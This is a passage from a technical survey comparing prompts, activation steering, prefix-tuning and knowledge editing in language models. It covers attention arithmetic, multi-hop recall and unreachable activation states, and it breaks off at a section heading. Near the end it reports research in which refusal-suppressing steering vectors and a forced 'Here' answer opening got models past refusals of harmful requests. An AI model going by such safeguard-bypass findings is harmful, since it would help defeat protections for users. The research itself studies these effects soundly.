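In *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) use a small experiment to show how context can select a skill that a model already learned in training. They trained a one-layer transformer on lists of digits, each followed by one of four continuations chosen at random: the digits in ascending order, in descending order, with one added to each, or with two added to each. The input didn't indicate which continuation to expect, so the model got each task right about a quarter of the time.

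Petrov and colleagues then learned a prefix for each task. A prefix is a set of vectors that takes the place of extra tokens at the start of every layer, and it can do everything a text prompt of the same length can do, and more. With the model's weights unchanged, the prefixes raised its accuracy on each task to between 90 and 98 percent. The researchers suggest that the attention layer prepares all four answers in parallel, and that the prefix pushes the activations into a region where the feed-forward layer selects one of them. An instruction to a large model may often work the same way, selecting from a far greater range of skills.

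### How much fits in one vector

A single vector might sometimes be enough to replace an instruction that only selects a skill. With the best settings, function vectors came close to a prompt's accuracy in about half of Da Silva and colleagues' tests. Those tasks have very short answers. For antonyms, the vector only has to encode "give the antonym" at one position, and the model's layers then find the antonym of the given word.

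Longer answers are harder to control with one vector, and the result depends on where the vector comes from. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) built steering vectors from different parts of a conversation. They tested them on Gemma 2 9B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, with targets that included mentioning cats, using many emojis and refusing requests. An answer counted as a success if it showed the target behaviour and remained readable. Vectors taken from the last token of a prompt containing the instruction and question succeeded 47.6 percent of the time on average, compared with 19.8 percent for vectors averaged over answers that already showed the behaviour.

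At the last token of the prompt, attention has already combined the instruction with the question, and the model is about to act on both. A finished answer contains many tokens at which an instruction would have had little effect, and averaging over them probably weakens the signal. This fits the uneven pattern that Heyman and Vandeputte measured. Averaging over the instruction, question and answer together also worked well, giving 42.6 percent, and on the Qwen model it did slightly better than using the last token.

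Ye and colleagues searched for the best layers and strengths, but even the best source failed more than half the time. A single vector captures part of an instruction, mainly the part that stays the same throughout the answer.

### Prompts and steering as changes in belief

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, offer a theory of that constant part. They treat a model as holding a degree of belief in a concept, such as "I am answering as a narcissist". Examples in the prompt are evidence for the concept, while steering changes the prior, the belief the model starts with before it sees any evidence. With N examples in the prompt and a steering strength of α, the theory predicts:

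log odds = b + cα + γN^β

The log odds are ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of an answer that fits the concept. They are zero when p is 50 percent. The number b is the starting belief, c measures the effect of steering, and γ measures the effect of the examples. The exponent β is below one because each new example adds less than the one before.

For instance, let b = −4, γ = 1 and β = 0.5. Without steering, the model needs 16 examples to reach 50 percent, since √16 = 4. If steering adds 2 to the log odds, 4 examples are enough. The same steering has a larger effect on behaviour when the model is already closer to 50 percent. It raises p from about 2 to 12 percent with no examples, but from 12 to 50 percent with 4 examples.

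Bigelow and colleagues tested the theory on Llama 3.1 8B with five personas, including narcissism and moral nihilism. The model read up to 128 statements with the persona's answers, then answered "Yes" or "No" when asked whether it would make a new statement itself. The researchers fitted the formula at some steering strengths and used it to predict the answer probabilities at others. The predictions correlated with the model's actual probabilities at 0.98 on average.

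That is a very good fit for a formula with four fitted constants, but it describes averages over many questions. It can't show what Braun found, which is that steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of individual questions. The relationship also stopped holding when the steering was too strong, and steering had no clear effect on another model, Phi-4-mini. The prompts contained examples instead of written instructions, and the answers were a single word, so the experiment provides little evidence about how an instruction acts over a long answer.

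The theory helps explain why steering worked about as well as prompting for broad traits but not for impersonating Marie Curie or using one exact word. A trait such as extraversion is close to a single belief that applies to every sentence, while the other tasks require different changes at different tokens.

### What an instruction cannot change

The mixing identity also shows a limit on what prompts can do. Adding an instruction multiplies the attention to every token of the text by the same factor, 1 − w. If a head gives 60 percent of its attention to one word and 30 percent to another, a prompt with w = 0.5 reduces them to 30 and 15 percent, so the first word still gets twice as much as the second. Changing the query and key matrices could reverse the order.

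Petrov and colleagues trained a small transformer to sort digits in ascending order, which it did with 91 percent accuracy. Fine-tuning all its weights taught it to sort in descending order with 85 percent accuracy, but with a learned prefix instead, its accuracy was zero. Descending order requires the attention head to attend to the largest digits first, and the prefix couldn't change which digits the head attended to first.

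In a 40-layer model trained on the four tasks with digits, a prefix did get the model to sort in ascending order and then add one, with 93 percent accuracy. This behaviour was new, but it combined two skills the model already had. The prefix reached only 1 percent accuracy on a task that required counting how often each digit appeared, which the model had never learned.

*PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) disputes the claim that prefixes cannot alter attention, and reports that they substantially change attention patterns in large language models. Both findings can be right, because the limit applies to the relative attention among the text's tokens within one layer. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives a general form of this limit. The prompt still changes the activations that reach the next layer, where queries and keys may then match differently. Petrov and colleagues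 acknowledge this effect but argue that it remains more restricted than what full fine-tuning can do.

Other theorists have proved that prompts can be extremely powerful. *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025), a survey, describes a proof that a suitable transformer, given the right prefix, can approximate any continuous function from sequences to sequences. Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, prove a similar result for a one-layer attention network with random weights and a broad class of smooth functions. These proofs use soft prompts or prefixes, which can contain any vectors. Unlike someone writing an instruction in English, Hsu and Lai calculate their prompt from the network's weights and the function they want, so the prompt itself contains the solution.

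Text is much more limited, partly because there are so few short texts. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of ten tokens and answers one-token questions with one token. There are 10¹⁰ ways to assign answers to the ten questions but only ten one-token prompts, so one-token prompts can't produce most of the assignments. In *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that for certain sets of questions, no fixed transformer can give every possible set of answers with text prompts of reasonable length. Most of those sets of answers are arbitrary, though, and people usually want answers that make sense.

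Pretraining imposes a more practical limit, because it fixes how a model updates on what it reads. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) illustrates this with a network trained to predict flips of coins with any chance of heads from 0 to 100 percent. No sequence of earlier flips can adapt this network to a world with only two kinds of coin, one that lands heads 20 percent of the time and one that lands heads 80 percent of the time. A long run of flips would narrow its predictions to one particular chance of heads, when they should allow for both kinds of coin. Even soft prompts could not fully adapt the network, while changing its weights gave more flexibility.

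None of this explains the results on AxBench or SteerEval. Their tasks mostly used skills the models already had, and a prompt should do well on such tasks.

### Dilution in long contexts

A long text can weaken an instruction even when the model has the skill it calls for. Suppose a 20-token instruction comes before a 180-token text, and a head gives every token the same match score. The instruction's share of the attention is then w = 20/200 = 0.1. If the text grows to 1,980 tokens, w falls to 0.01. To keep w at 0.1, the instruction's scores would have to rise by 2.4 relative to the text's. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* makes the same point about learned prefixes, whose share of attention shrinks when the input is long relative to the prefix.

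Trained attention heads don't score every token equally, and a head that strongly matches instructions may keep w high for a long time. The model's earlier answers can also help, because text already written in the requested style serves as examples. Neither effect is guaranteed, which may be why models can follow their instructions less closely in long conversations.

Yu and colleagues prove that a prompt much shorter than the task has little effect on the later part of the output, and that a much longer one can outweigh the question, so that the model gives the same answer to different questions. They recommend keeping the prompt's length in proportion to the answer's. A steering vector added at every token avoids this trade-off because its size does not depend on how much text the model has read.

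## Why a fact in the prompt reaches its consequences and an edited fact often does not

When asked which country the Eiffel Tower is in, a model whose prompt says the tower is in Rome will usually answer "Italy", while a model whose weights were edited to move it there often still answers "France". Attention makes a fact in the prompt available to every later token, just as it does an instruction. A weight edit acts in one or a few layers, and only when a particular key appears. This limitation affects questions that depend on the new fact much more than questions about the fact itself.

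### One question in two models

If the Eiffel Tower were in Rome, completing the sentence "The country where the Eiffel Tower stands is" would take two steps, from the tower to Rome and from Rome to Italy.

In a model edited with ROME, the changed layer responds to the key at "Tower" and adds the new value to the stream there. Attention copies information from "Tower" to the last token, "is", and the remaining layers have to turn it into "Italy". This can fail for several reasons. ROME computes the value to make the model answer "Rome", without requiring that it also lead to "Italy". The model may also have learned the tower's country as a separate fact, and can then answer "France" without using the city. Or the information about Rome may reach the last token too late for the remaining layers to find the country.

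Now suppose the weights are unedited and the prompt begins "The Eiffel Tower stands in Rome." The word "Rome" has its own stream from the first layer to the last. The early and middle layers can add what the model knows about the city to that stream, including its country, as they would in any text about Rome. By the time the last token attends to "Rome", the stream probably already contains Italy, so the second step no longer has to come after the first.

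### Where each step happens

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, traced the two steps in unedited models. They built 82,020 questions from Wikidata, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The first step leads to John Lennon and the second to Yoko Ono. For each model, they removed questions that it could answer without the song's title or without the word "performer", because it might be using a shortcut to answer them.

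To find what the model had computed at each layer, they used Patchscopes, a method that copies an activation into a second prompt designed to make the model describe it. If the description named Lennon, they counted the first step as complete. The table gives the average layer at which each name first appeared, with Lennon read from the token "Imagine" and Ono from the last token. For every failed question, the model could recall both facts separately.

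| Model | Total layers | Lennon, correct | Lennon, failed | Ono, correct | Ono, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 16.2 | 17.5 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 16.9 | 16.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 11.9 | 13.5 | 17.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 29.2 | 30.7 | 35.9 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 14.1 | 13.6 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 13.5 | 17.2 |

In all six models, the first name appeared before the second. In four of them, the first name appeared later on failed questions than on correct ones, but in the other two it appeared slightly earlier. So the first name appearing late is probably not the only cause of failure.

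Biran and colleagues tested the idea more directly with back-patching. They took an activation from a later layer, put it back into an earlier layer at the same token, and let the model continue from there. This gives the model extra layers to finish the computation. Back-patching corrected 32 to 66 percent of the failed questions, depending on the model and the token. However, a question counted as corrected if any pair of layers worked, so some of the successes may be due to chance after trying many pairs.

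The timing problem is more serious when the edited fact is the second step. *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes an edit that changes the capital of Spain from Madrid to Hartford. The edited model answers "Hartford" when asked for the capital of Spain, but it still answers "Madrid" when asked for the capital of the country where Pablo Picasso held citizenship. The second question doesn't include the name Spain, so the model has to work it out.

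Zhang and colleagues studied how this happens in GPT-J, which has 28 layers. They used the unembedding matrix to convert the last token's activation at each layer into scores for words. The score for the unstated subject (Spain, in this example) peaked at layers 15 to 17, and the score for the final answer peaked at layers 21 to 24. When they suppressed the unstated subject in the feed-forward outputs of layers 17 to 21, the answer became less probable. So the model looks up the capital in these later layers, but uses earlier ones when the question names Spain. An edit confined to the earlier layers doesn't change the later lookup, which still gives Madrid.

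This is consistent with the result from Hase and colleagues that a fact's apparent location is a poor guide to where to edit it, because that result concerns direct questions. The Picasso question is indirect, so a layer can't respond to "Spain" until the model has identified Spain as the subject.

Zhang and colleagues therefore edit the later layers too, using two-step prompts, and report much better results on multi-step questions. *ACE* (2025) also introduces an editor that changes deep layers, and tests the effect of those changes. In one example, the edited chain runs from an unstated sport, basketball, to the USA. With the deep edit masked, the model still reached basketball, but activation at the token where it produces the answer fell by more than 40 percent. Both results suggest that an editor has to change the same fact in more than one place.

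### Reversed questions

Extra layers would not help with a question that runs backwards, such as one that asks which famous iron tower stands in Rome. Let k be the Eiffel Tower's key and r the key at "Rome". ROME changes the layer's output at "Rome" by:

Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀr

If the two keys have no overlap, this is zero, and the layer does what it did before the edit. Some overlap would not help much either, because Λ pushes the model towards the answer "Rome", but the question needs "Eiffel Tower". The editor would have to make a second edit, with r as its key, that adds the tower without displacing the Colosseum.

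A prompt avoids the problem because the sentence "The Eiffel Tower stands in Rome" contains both names. At a later token, the model can match "Rome" in the question with "Rome" in that sentence and copy the tower's name.

Ordinary fine-tuning often fails on reversed questions too, although it isn't tied to one layer or one key. Berglund and colleagues named this failure the reversal curse. If the training text always puts a person's name before a description, training makes the description more probable after the name but never directly makes the name more probable after the description. So edited facts fail on reversed questions partly because learning facts through the weights has this problem in general.

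### The same facts in the prompt and in the training data

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) compared fine-tuning with prompting in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. To make the comparison fair, they gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the same documents either as fine-tuning data or in its prompt. They then tested the model on conclusions that the documents implied but did not state, scoring the probabilities it gave to several possible answers.

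One set, from Berglund and colleagues, had 3,600 training examples about fictional celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". For the celebrities in the test, the training examples always gave the name before the description. The test showed the model only the description and had it pick the right name out of four. With the documents in the prompt, the model was right almost every time. After fine-tuning, it was almost never right, although guessing would give 25 percent. The fine-tuned model always chose names that had come at the end of training examples, so its score reflects a strong bias as well as missing knowledge.

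The other sets used invented words, so that the model could not rely on what it already knew:

| Documents | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 100 comparisons, each repeated in 10 examples | "femp are more dangerous than glon", tested in reverse | Prompt better, by a smaller margin |
| 69 syllogisms | "All glon are yomp. All troff are glon." | Prompt much better; fine-tuning somewhat above chance |
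| 2,200 short articles on 110 categories | Animals and objects with their properties, all renamed | Prompt better overall, by a margin that varied with the type of question |

Two results from the articles were exceptions. First, fine-tuning did better than chance on reversals, probably because other statements supported the same conclusion. A model that has learned that eagles have wings may connect eagles with birds, even if it never saw "eagles are a type of bird". Second, when the only fact that training gave about a category was its parent category, the prompt did hardly any better than fine-tuning, and neither did well.

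The prompt's advantage also depends on the model and the material. On some types of question, including syllogisms, a smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, did worse with the articles in its prompt than after fine-tuning on them. When Lampinen and colleagues replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense words, the larger model's score with the articles in its prompt fell considerably.

Lampinen and colleagues then used the model's ability to draw inferences from its prompt to improve its training data. They asked it to rephrase and reverse individual sentences, and they also gave it all the documents in a prompt and asked it to write down what followed from each one. Fine-tuning on the original documents together with these inferences brought the celebrity score close to the score from prompting. On the articles, it often did better than prompting. The original documents already implied these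 inferences, but fine-tuning worked much better when the training text stated them.

*Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen, 2026) found a limit to this gain in a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Adding inferences to the training data helped with the facts those inferences covered. But on a second set of facts, which the model had learned without added inferences, it brought no measurable improvement over ordinary fine-tuning. The paper also confirmed that a model fine-tuned on a fact often fails to infer its consequences, though this is not an independent replication because two of the researchers had also worked on the first study.

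As an alternative, they trained the model to reason in writing about what it had learned. On syllogisms, this worked about as well as putting all the documents in the prompt, and the skill carried over to the second set of facts. But it did much worse than prompting on strict reversals, where no other facts lead to the answer. The model couldn't recall a name from its description, so it had to propose names and check each one in the direction it had learned, and it often made mistakes when checking.

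Models have to learn how to reverse a fact given in the prompt. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) describes models trained on synthetic facts about family relations and tested on people who did not appear in training. With enough training examples that followed the reversal rule, accuracy on reversed relations reached about 95 percent. Accuracy on a harder rule, that a father's father is a grandfather, rose from almost 0 to 47.6 percent when the researchers doubled the training set. The models could not have stored anything about the new people, so they must have learned rules that work on whatever facts they receive. Large models have seen such rules followed in an enormous amount of text, and they can apply what they learned to a fact in the prompt.

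### When written reasoning helps an edit and when it undoes it

Writing down an intermediate answer solves the timing problem. Once an edited model has written "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome", the word "Rome" is part of the text and passes through every layer from the first. This works much like back-patching, but nobody has to choose the layers. It would explain why edited models do better on MQuAKE when they write out the intermediate facts. *EngramEdit* (2026) reports the same benefit for an editor that stores changed facts in a separate memory activated by particular pieces of text. Each written step can activate the next changed fact, and the method kept its advantage on questions with four steps.

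But more writing also gives the model more chances to recall something that conflicts with the edit. Ren and colleagues found several such cases in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B besides the Dagobert answer. One edit made Darius III, a Persian king, the spouse of Atreus, a king in Greek myth. The model's reasoning began with "Darius III of Persia" and placed Atreus in the Persian Empire to match. The model then wrote, "Wait, but I thought Atreus was a Greek name", and in its final answer rejected the marriage, citing the lack of any historical record.

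Another edit was supposed to place the star Tau Herculis in a constellation named Hornax. The model treated Hornax as the name of the star and answered that the constellation was Hercules, which is correct. The edit had changed the first word of the answer but not the model's other information about the star, which was enough to restore the original fact.

These are single cases, but Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution*, measured how often models state an edited fact and then deny it. In one example, a Llama 3.1 8B model edited with AlphaEdit to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome gave the new location, then contradicted itself and went back to Paris. Across five editing methods, Llama 3.1 8B took back the new fact in 4.1 to 29.3 percent of its answers to direct questions. It did so more often when the question offered both the old and the new answer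 and asked for some background first.

Li, Zhang and colleagues also forced an unedited Qwen 2.5 7B model to begin its answer with the new fact, and it went on to deny the fact 95.6 percent of the time. They conclude that such conflicts are inherent in overwriting isolated facts. That seems too strong, because an unedited model still has all its old knowledge and should correct a false statement in its own answer. Edited models denied the new fact much less often, which suggests that the edits did weaken the old one.

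When the prompt explained the change, for example by describing how a diplomatic agreement led to the tower being moved to Rome, the same model denied the new fact only 6.6 percent of the time. With an explanation, what the model learned in training no longer conflicts with the new fact, since the tower could have stood in Paris before it moved. The "Imagine that" in the RippleEdits prompts may help for a similar reason, as an instruction not to judge the statement against what the model learned in training.

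A model can learn some of this behaviour through its weights. Li, Zhang and colleagues developed CODE (Causal On-policy Distillation for Editing), in which the teacher is the model with the explanation in its prompt. The same model writes answers without the explanation, and training moves its predictions towards the teacher's. On two-step questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored 67.0 percent with CODE and 14.0 percent with AlphaEdit. It denied the new fact in 6.5 percent of cases with CODE and 29.4 percent with AlphaEdit. When the researchers replaced the explanation with the bare fact, CODE's two-step score fell to 14.8 percent. CODE is much slower than methods like ROME. A single edit took 569 seconds on one graphics card, or 55 seconds per edit in a batch of 90, and the researchers did not test larger batches.

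An edited fact can conflict with the input as well as with the model's memory. *CRANE* (2026) examines edits to reasoning models that also take in images. When an edited fact contradicted the picture, the model's reasoning described what the picture showed and rejected the edit. Such edits scored almost perfectly under teacher forcing because it skips the written reasoning, but none succeeded when the model wrote freely.

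Putting a new fact in the prompt can also disrupt a model's reasoning if the fact contradicts the model's knowledge. *Decoupling Reasoning and Knowledge Injection for In-Context Knowledge Editing* (2025) compares the reasoning that models write before and after someone changes a fact through the prompt. The steps should stay the same, so a question about the tower's country should still go from the building to the city to the country, even if the city has changed. On a scale where 1.00 means identical steps, none of the methods tested scored above 0.65. These methods were elaborate systems for multi-step questions, so a single sentence in the prompt might disturb the reasoning less.

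### Why this doesn't apply to style

The failure of an edited fact to reach its consequences explains why an edited model can do badly on indirect questions even after a single edit. It doesn't explain why a model stops producing ordinary sentences after hundreds of edits, or why steered answers lose relevance and fluency even when the concept comes through clearly. Mentioning baseball, for example, doesn't require the model to look anything up in a later layer, and no one will ask the question in reverse. A steering vector also acts at every token it is added to, so it can't fail for lack of the right key.

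## Internal states that no prompt produces

Distribution shift may also help explain why prompting often works better than steering. A transformer's later layers were trained on activations that earlier layers computed from text, but a steering vector can put the residual stream into a state that no text would produce. This could explain why strong steering makes text repetitive or ungrammatical even when the vector points in a sensible direction.

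*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that steering almost always produces internal states that no prompt can produce exactly. The proof doesn't address whether those states lead to worse answers.

### The proof

A function is surjective if its outputs cover the whole target space. Here the function maps a prompt to an activation at a chosen layer and token, and the target space is the set of all possible activation vectors.

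Text comes in discrete tokens, so one could list every possible prompt, starting with those of one token, then those of two, and so on. This makes the set of prompts countable. Activation space is continuous, and no list can include all its points, so most of them are states that no prompt can produce.

A steered activation might still happen to land on one of the listed points. To rule this out, Mishra and colleagues build on an earlier result by Nikolaou and colleagues, that two different prompts almost surely give different activations. Let Θ stand for all the model's weights, and a(Θ) and b(Θ) for the activations from the two prompts. Their squared distance is:

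g(Θ) = ‖a(Θ) − b(Θ)‖²

If the functions inside the network are smooth enough, g is real-analytic, meaning it equals its Taylor series around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, just as sin x is zero only at isolated points. So if the two activations differ for even one choice of weights, they have probability zero of matching when the weights are drawn at random, as they are at the start of training. Nikolaou and colleagues showed that this remains true after a finite amount of training.

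Mishra and colleagues then let b(Θ) be a steered activation. A difference-in-means vector is a real-analytic function of the weights, like the activations it comes from, so g is still real-analytic. They construct weights for which a(Θ) and b(Θ) differ, in one case by setting everything to zero except the vectors that encode a token's position. Any single prompt therefore has probability zero of matching the steered activation. Since there are only countably many prompts, almost surely none of them matches it.

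Someone can choose a steering vector that makes an activation match the one another prompt produces at a given token, but Mishra and colleagues prove that the two runs almost surely differ at the next token. Suppose the activation to be steered is (1, 0) and the other prompt gives (3, 1). Adding (2, 1) makes them equal. At the next token, the two activations might be (0, 2) and (1, 5). A match would then require adding (1, 3), but steering adds (2, 1) again. The result depends on the vector being fixed, since a method that could choose a new vector at every token could copy another prompt's activations exactly.

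The theorem also assumes exact real numbers, while computers round them. An activation in Llama 3.2 1B consists of 2,048 numbers. If each number is stored in 16 bits, the activation can take about 10⁹⁸⁶⁴ different values, but a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ prompts of 2,000 tokens. Some of those prompts must share an activation at their last token, so the claim that every prompt has its own activation isn't strictly true on a real computer. But this doesn't show that any prompt produces a steered activation, and Mishra and colleagues didn't find such a prompt when they searched.

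### Searching for a matching prompt

The tests covered three small models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 1 billion weights. One steering vector suppressed refusals of harmful requests, and another gave the model an "evil" persona. The tests used ten prompts for each vector.

The first test used an algorithm that works backwards from activations to a prompt. At the first position, it tries every token in the vocabulary until one reproduces the given activation, then keeps that token and moves on to the next position. With ordinary activations, the distance between the right token's activation and the given one was close to zero, and the algorithm recovered every prompt. With steered activations, it failed at the first token for every model and every prompt, because even the nearest token's activation was far from the given one.

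When Mishra and colleagues made the algorithm accept the nearest token anyway, it usually rebuilt the original prompt word for word, even at high steering strengths. Steering had moved the activations away from those of the original prompt, but not close to those of any other prompt the search considered. Given the rebuilt prompt, the model answered normally.

That search covered only prompts of the original length, so Mishra and colleagues also tested longer ones. They put up to 64 examples of answered harmful requests before a new request, then measured how far the model's activations were from the steered ones at the same tokens. In all three models, the distance was smallest with no examples. In the Llama model, it grew as they added examples, even though the model refused less often with 32 or 64 of them. The examples and the steering vector had a similar effect on behaviour but produced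 different internal states. Even when the Llama model copied out a steered answer word for word, its activations didn't match the steered ones.

The theorem of Mishra and colleagues covers only exact activations, although they sometimes make the stronger claim that no real prompt exhibits the steered behaviour. Their own results show that text can often produce much the same behaviour. When they made Llama 3 8B begin its answer with the word "Here", the share of harmful requests it did not refuse rose from 3.8 to 92.8 percent, compared with 99.0 percent under steering. But a version of the model with extra safety training refused every request despite the "Here" opening, while steering still got past its refusals 91 percent of the time.

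### Unreachable states can be harmless

Almost every point in activation space is unreachable, meaning that no prompt produces it. Changing one number in a reachable activation by a billionth almost surely makes it unreachable, but will hardly ever change the model's answer. The theorem would apply just as well to a steering vector that improved every answer. The model may also handle some reachable activations poorly, such as those produced by a prompt of random characters.

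To attribute bad answers to distribution shift, researchers therefore need to know how far steered activations are from typical ones, and whether answers get worse with distance. They also need to compare steering that keeps activations typical with steering that makes them atypical. Many researchers picture typical activations as lying on or near a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. *Why Steering Works* (2026) only assumes in its theory that models lose capability when activations move away from this surface.

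*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) compared altered activations with ordinary ones for three common kinds of intervention, including mean-difference vectors and sparse autoencoders. In all three, the altered activations differed from ordinary ones more than two samples of ordinary activations differed from each other.

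However, the distance an activation is moved poorly predicts, on its own, how much the model's behavior is disrupted. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) describes Gurnee's finding that replacing activations with an SAE's reconstructions of them changed the model's predictions more than replacing them with random vectors at the same distance from the originals. Direction also matters, since even a very large change has no effect if it is in a direction the next layer ignores.

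Grant and colleagues also give a small example of a harmful case. A network sorts activations of four numbers into classes A and B. One of its three hidden units computes max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄). The mean of the class A activations minus the mean of the class B activations is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adding this vector to a class B activation should turn it into class A:

| Activation | Source | h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄ | Unit's output |
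|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1, 0) | Class A | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1, 1, 0) | Class A | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) | Class B | −1 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 1, 1) | Class B | −2 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | Class B plus the vector | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The steering vector makes the network pick class A, as intended, but the whole effect comes from a hidden unit that no ordinary input activates. The other two hidden units output zero. In an extended version of the network, the same vector produces a third, unintended class in some contexts, and a researcher who tested it only in other contexts would miss this. The example is artificial, but it shows how a vector can pass its tests and still cause odd behaviour elsewhere.

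### Steering along a curve

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared steering that follows the manifold with steering that leaves it. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and averaged the layer-28 activations for each correct answer. The seven averages form a loop in calendar order.

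A straight line between two days cuts across the loop. If the days were evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, the midpoint of the line from Monday to Thursday would be 0.22 from the centre, far from every day. The midpoint of the route around the circle would lie between Tuesday and Wednesday.

Wurgaft and colleagues replaced the model's activation with points along each route and recorded the probability of each answer. Along the curve, the most likely answer moved through the days in order. Along the straight line it jumped between days that are not neighbours, and in some of the tasks unrelated words became more likely than any single correct kind of answer near the middle. The researchers then measured how far the probabilities were from those the model gives without intervention, added up over the whole route:

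| Task | Straight line | Curve |
|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

The straight line did about 2.8 times worse on average, which is good evidence that leaving the manifold makes a model's output less natural. But both routes end at the same activation, so someone who only wanted to change "Monday" to "Thursday" could jump straight there. The problem arises when a push stops partway or goes too far, which can easily happen in ordinary steering because nothing marks where to stop. Fitting a curve to the days of the week is also much easier than fitting one to a trait such as politeness.

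### Moving steered activations back

A method from Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, works without a known curve. They trained a diffusion model, the kind of network often used to generate images, on a billion activations from a Llama model. It learns to remove random noise from activations. To correct a steered activation z, they first mix it with noise ε:

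z_noisy = 0.5z + 0.5ε

The diffusion model then removes the noise in 20 small steps, replacing the fine detail that the noise hid with values typical of ordinary activations. The steered concept mostly survives because it is a large part of z.

Luo and colleagues tested this on 500 SAE features and on vectors for three personality traits, using Llama models with 8 billion weights. At the same concept rating, the corrected text was more fluent. In one example, the model kept repeating "the determination of the method for" when steered with a feature for scientific testing, and the correction produced a readable sentence about official testing methods. In tests on a smaller model, the correction helped most when the steering vector was at least as long as a typical activation, and diffusion models trained with more computation worked better.

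The comparison holds the strength of the concept fixed, so the gain can't come simply from weaker steering, and atypical activations must cause some of the lost fluency. But much of the loss remains after the correction. The paper's example "evil" answers score only 34 out of 100 for fluency, with or without it. Luo and colleagues also did not rate whether answers stayed relevant to the request, though lost relevance is a large part of why steering scores badly on AxBench, and they did not compare the corrected steering with a prompt.

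### How later layers respond to a push

Later layers partly absorb small disturbances. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) describes regions of activation space where small changes barely affect the output, separated by boundaries where a small change can affect it a lot. Models with random weights have no such regions, and the boundaries sharpen during training.

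How much a model absorbs depends on the direction of the push. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, rotated activations at an early layer towards a chosen direction and measured the change near the end of the network. They recorded how large a push had to be before that change passed a threshold, first for two directions separately and then for mixtures of both. If s₁ and s₂ are the sizes needed along each direction alone, a mixture with parts x and y reaches the threshold when:

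(x/s₁)^p + (y/s₂)^p = 1

If p = 2, only the overall size of the push matters, once each direction is measured against its own threshold. Random directions gave a p of 2.03 on average, SAE directions gave 2.28, and directions from contrasting prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", gave 2.42. The result for contrasting prompts held in six models. At p = 2.42, with s₁ = s₂, an even mixture of two directions has to be about 6 percent larger than a push along either one alone to reach the threshold.

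The difference is small, but it suggests that models are slightly more sensitive to directions with a clear meaning than to blends of them. This fits the idea that models learn during training to ignore weak interference between overlapping features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim acknowledge that small pushes could have little effect for another reason, such as later layers moving activations back towards the manifold.

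There is some evidence of such a return. A vector added to the residual stream stays there unless later layers add something that points against it. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) found that later layers of Llama 3.1 8B do this, shrinking the component along the injected vector. When they added a vector to one of ten sentences at an early layer, the model could still identify that sentence up to 88 percent of the time.

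Models also compensate when researchers switch off one of their components, a behavior called self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz et al., 2023) reported that removing one attention layer could cause another to make up for the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found self-repair in many models, but it was incomplete and varied from prompt to prompt, sometimes more than making up for the loss.

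Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer a simple explanation. They asked four models whether statements were true or false, and found that in each model one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the verdict. They set these neurons to different levels λ, where 1 is the normal value, −1 is the value for the opposite statement and 0 is halfway between. A later component's contribution to the correct verdict roughly followed a straight line:

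E(λ) = own + γλ

The number "own" is the part of the component's contribution that doesn't depend on those neurons. Suppose it is 0.5 and γ is −1. In normal operation λ is 1, so the component contributes −0.5, which works against the verdict. Removing the signal sets λ to 0, and the component then contributes 0.5. The component follows the same rule in both cases, although the change can look as if it is compensating for the missing signal.

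Of the 81 later components tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Ahmad and colleagues chose components whose weights favour or suppress words for truth and falsehood, so the proportions may differ elsewhere in the models. The response also levelled off once they pushed λ below −1. If later layers respond to steering in the same way, they will partly cancel a weak push but will be unable to cancel a very strong one. That would leave only a narrow range of useful strengths.

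### Recovering in the middle of an answer

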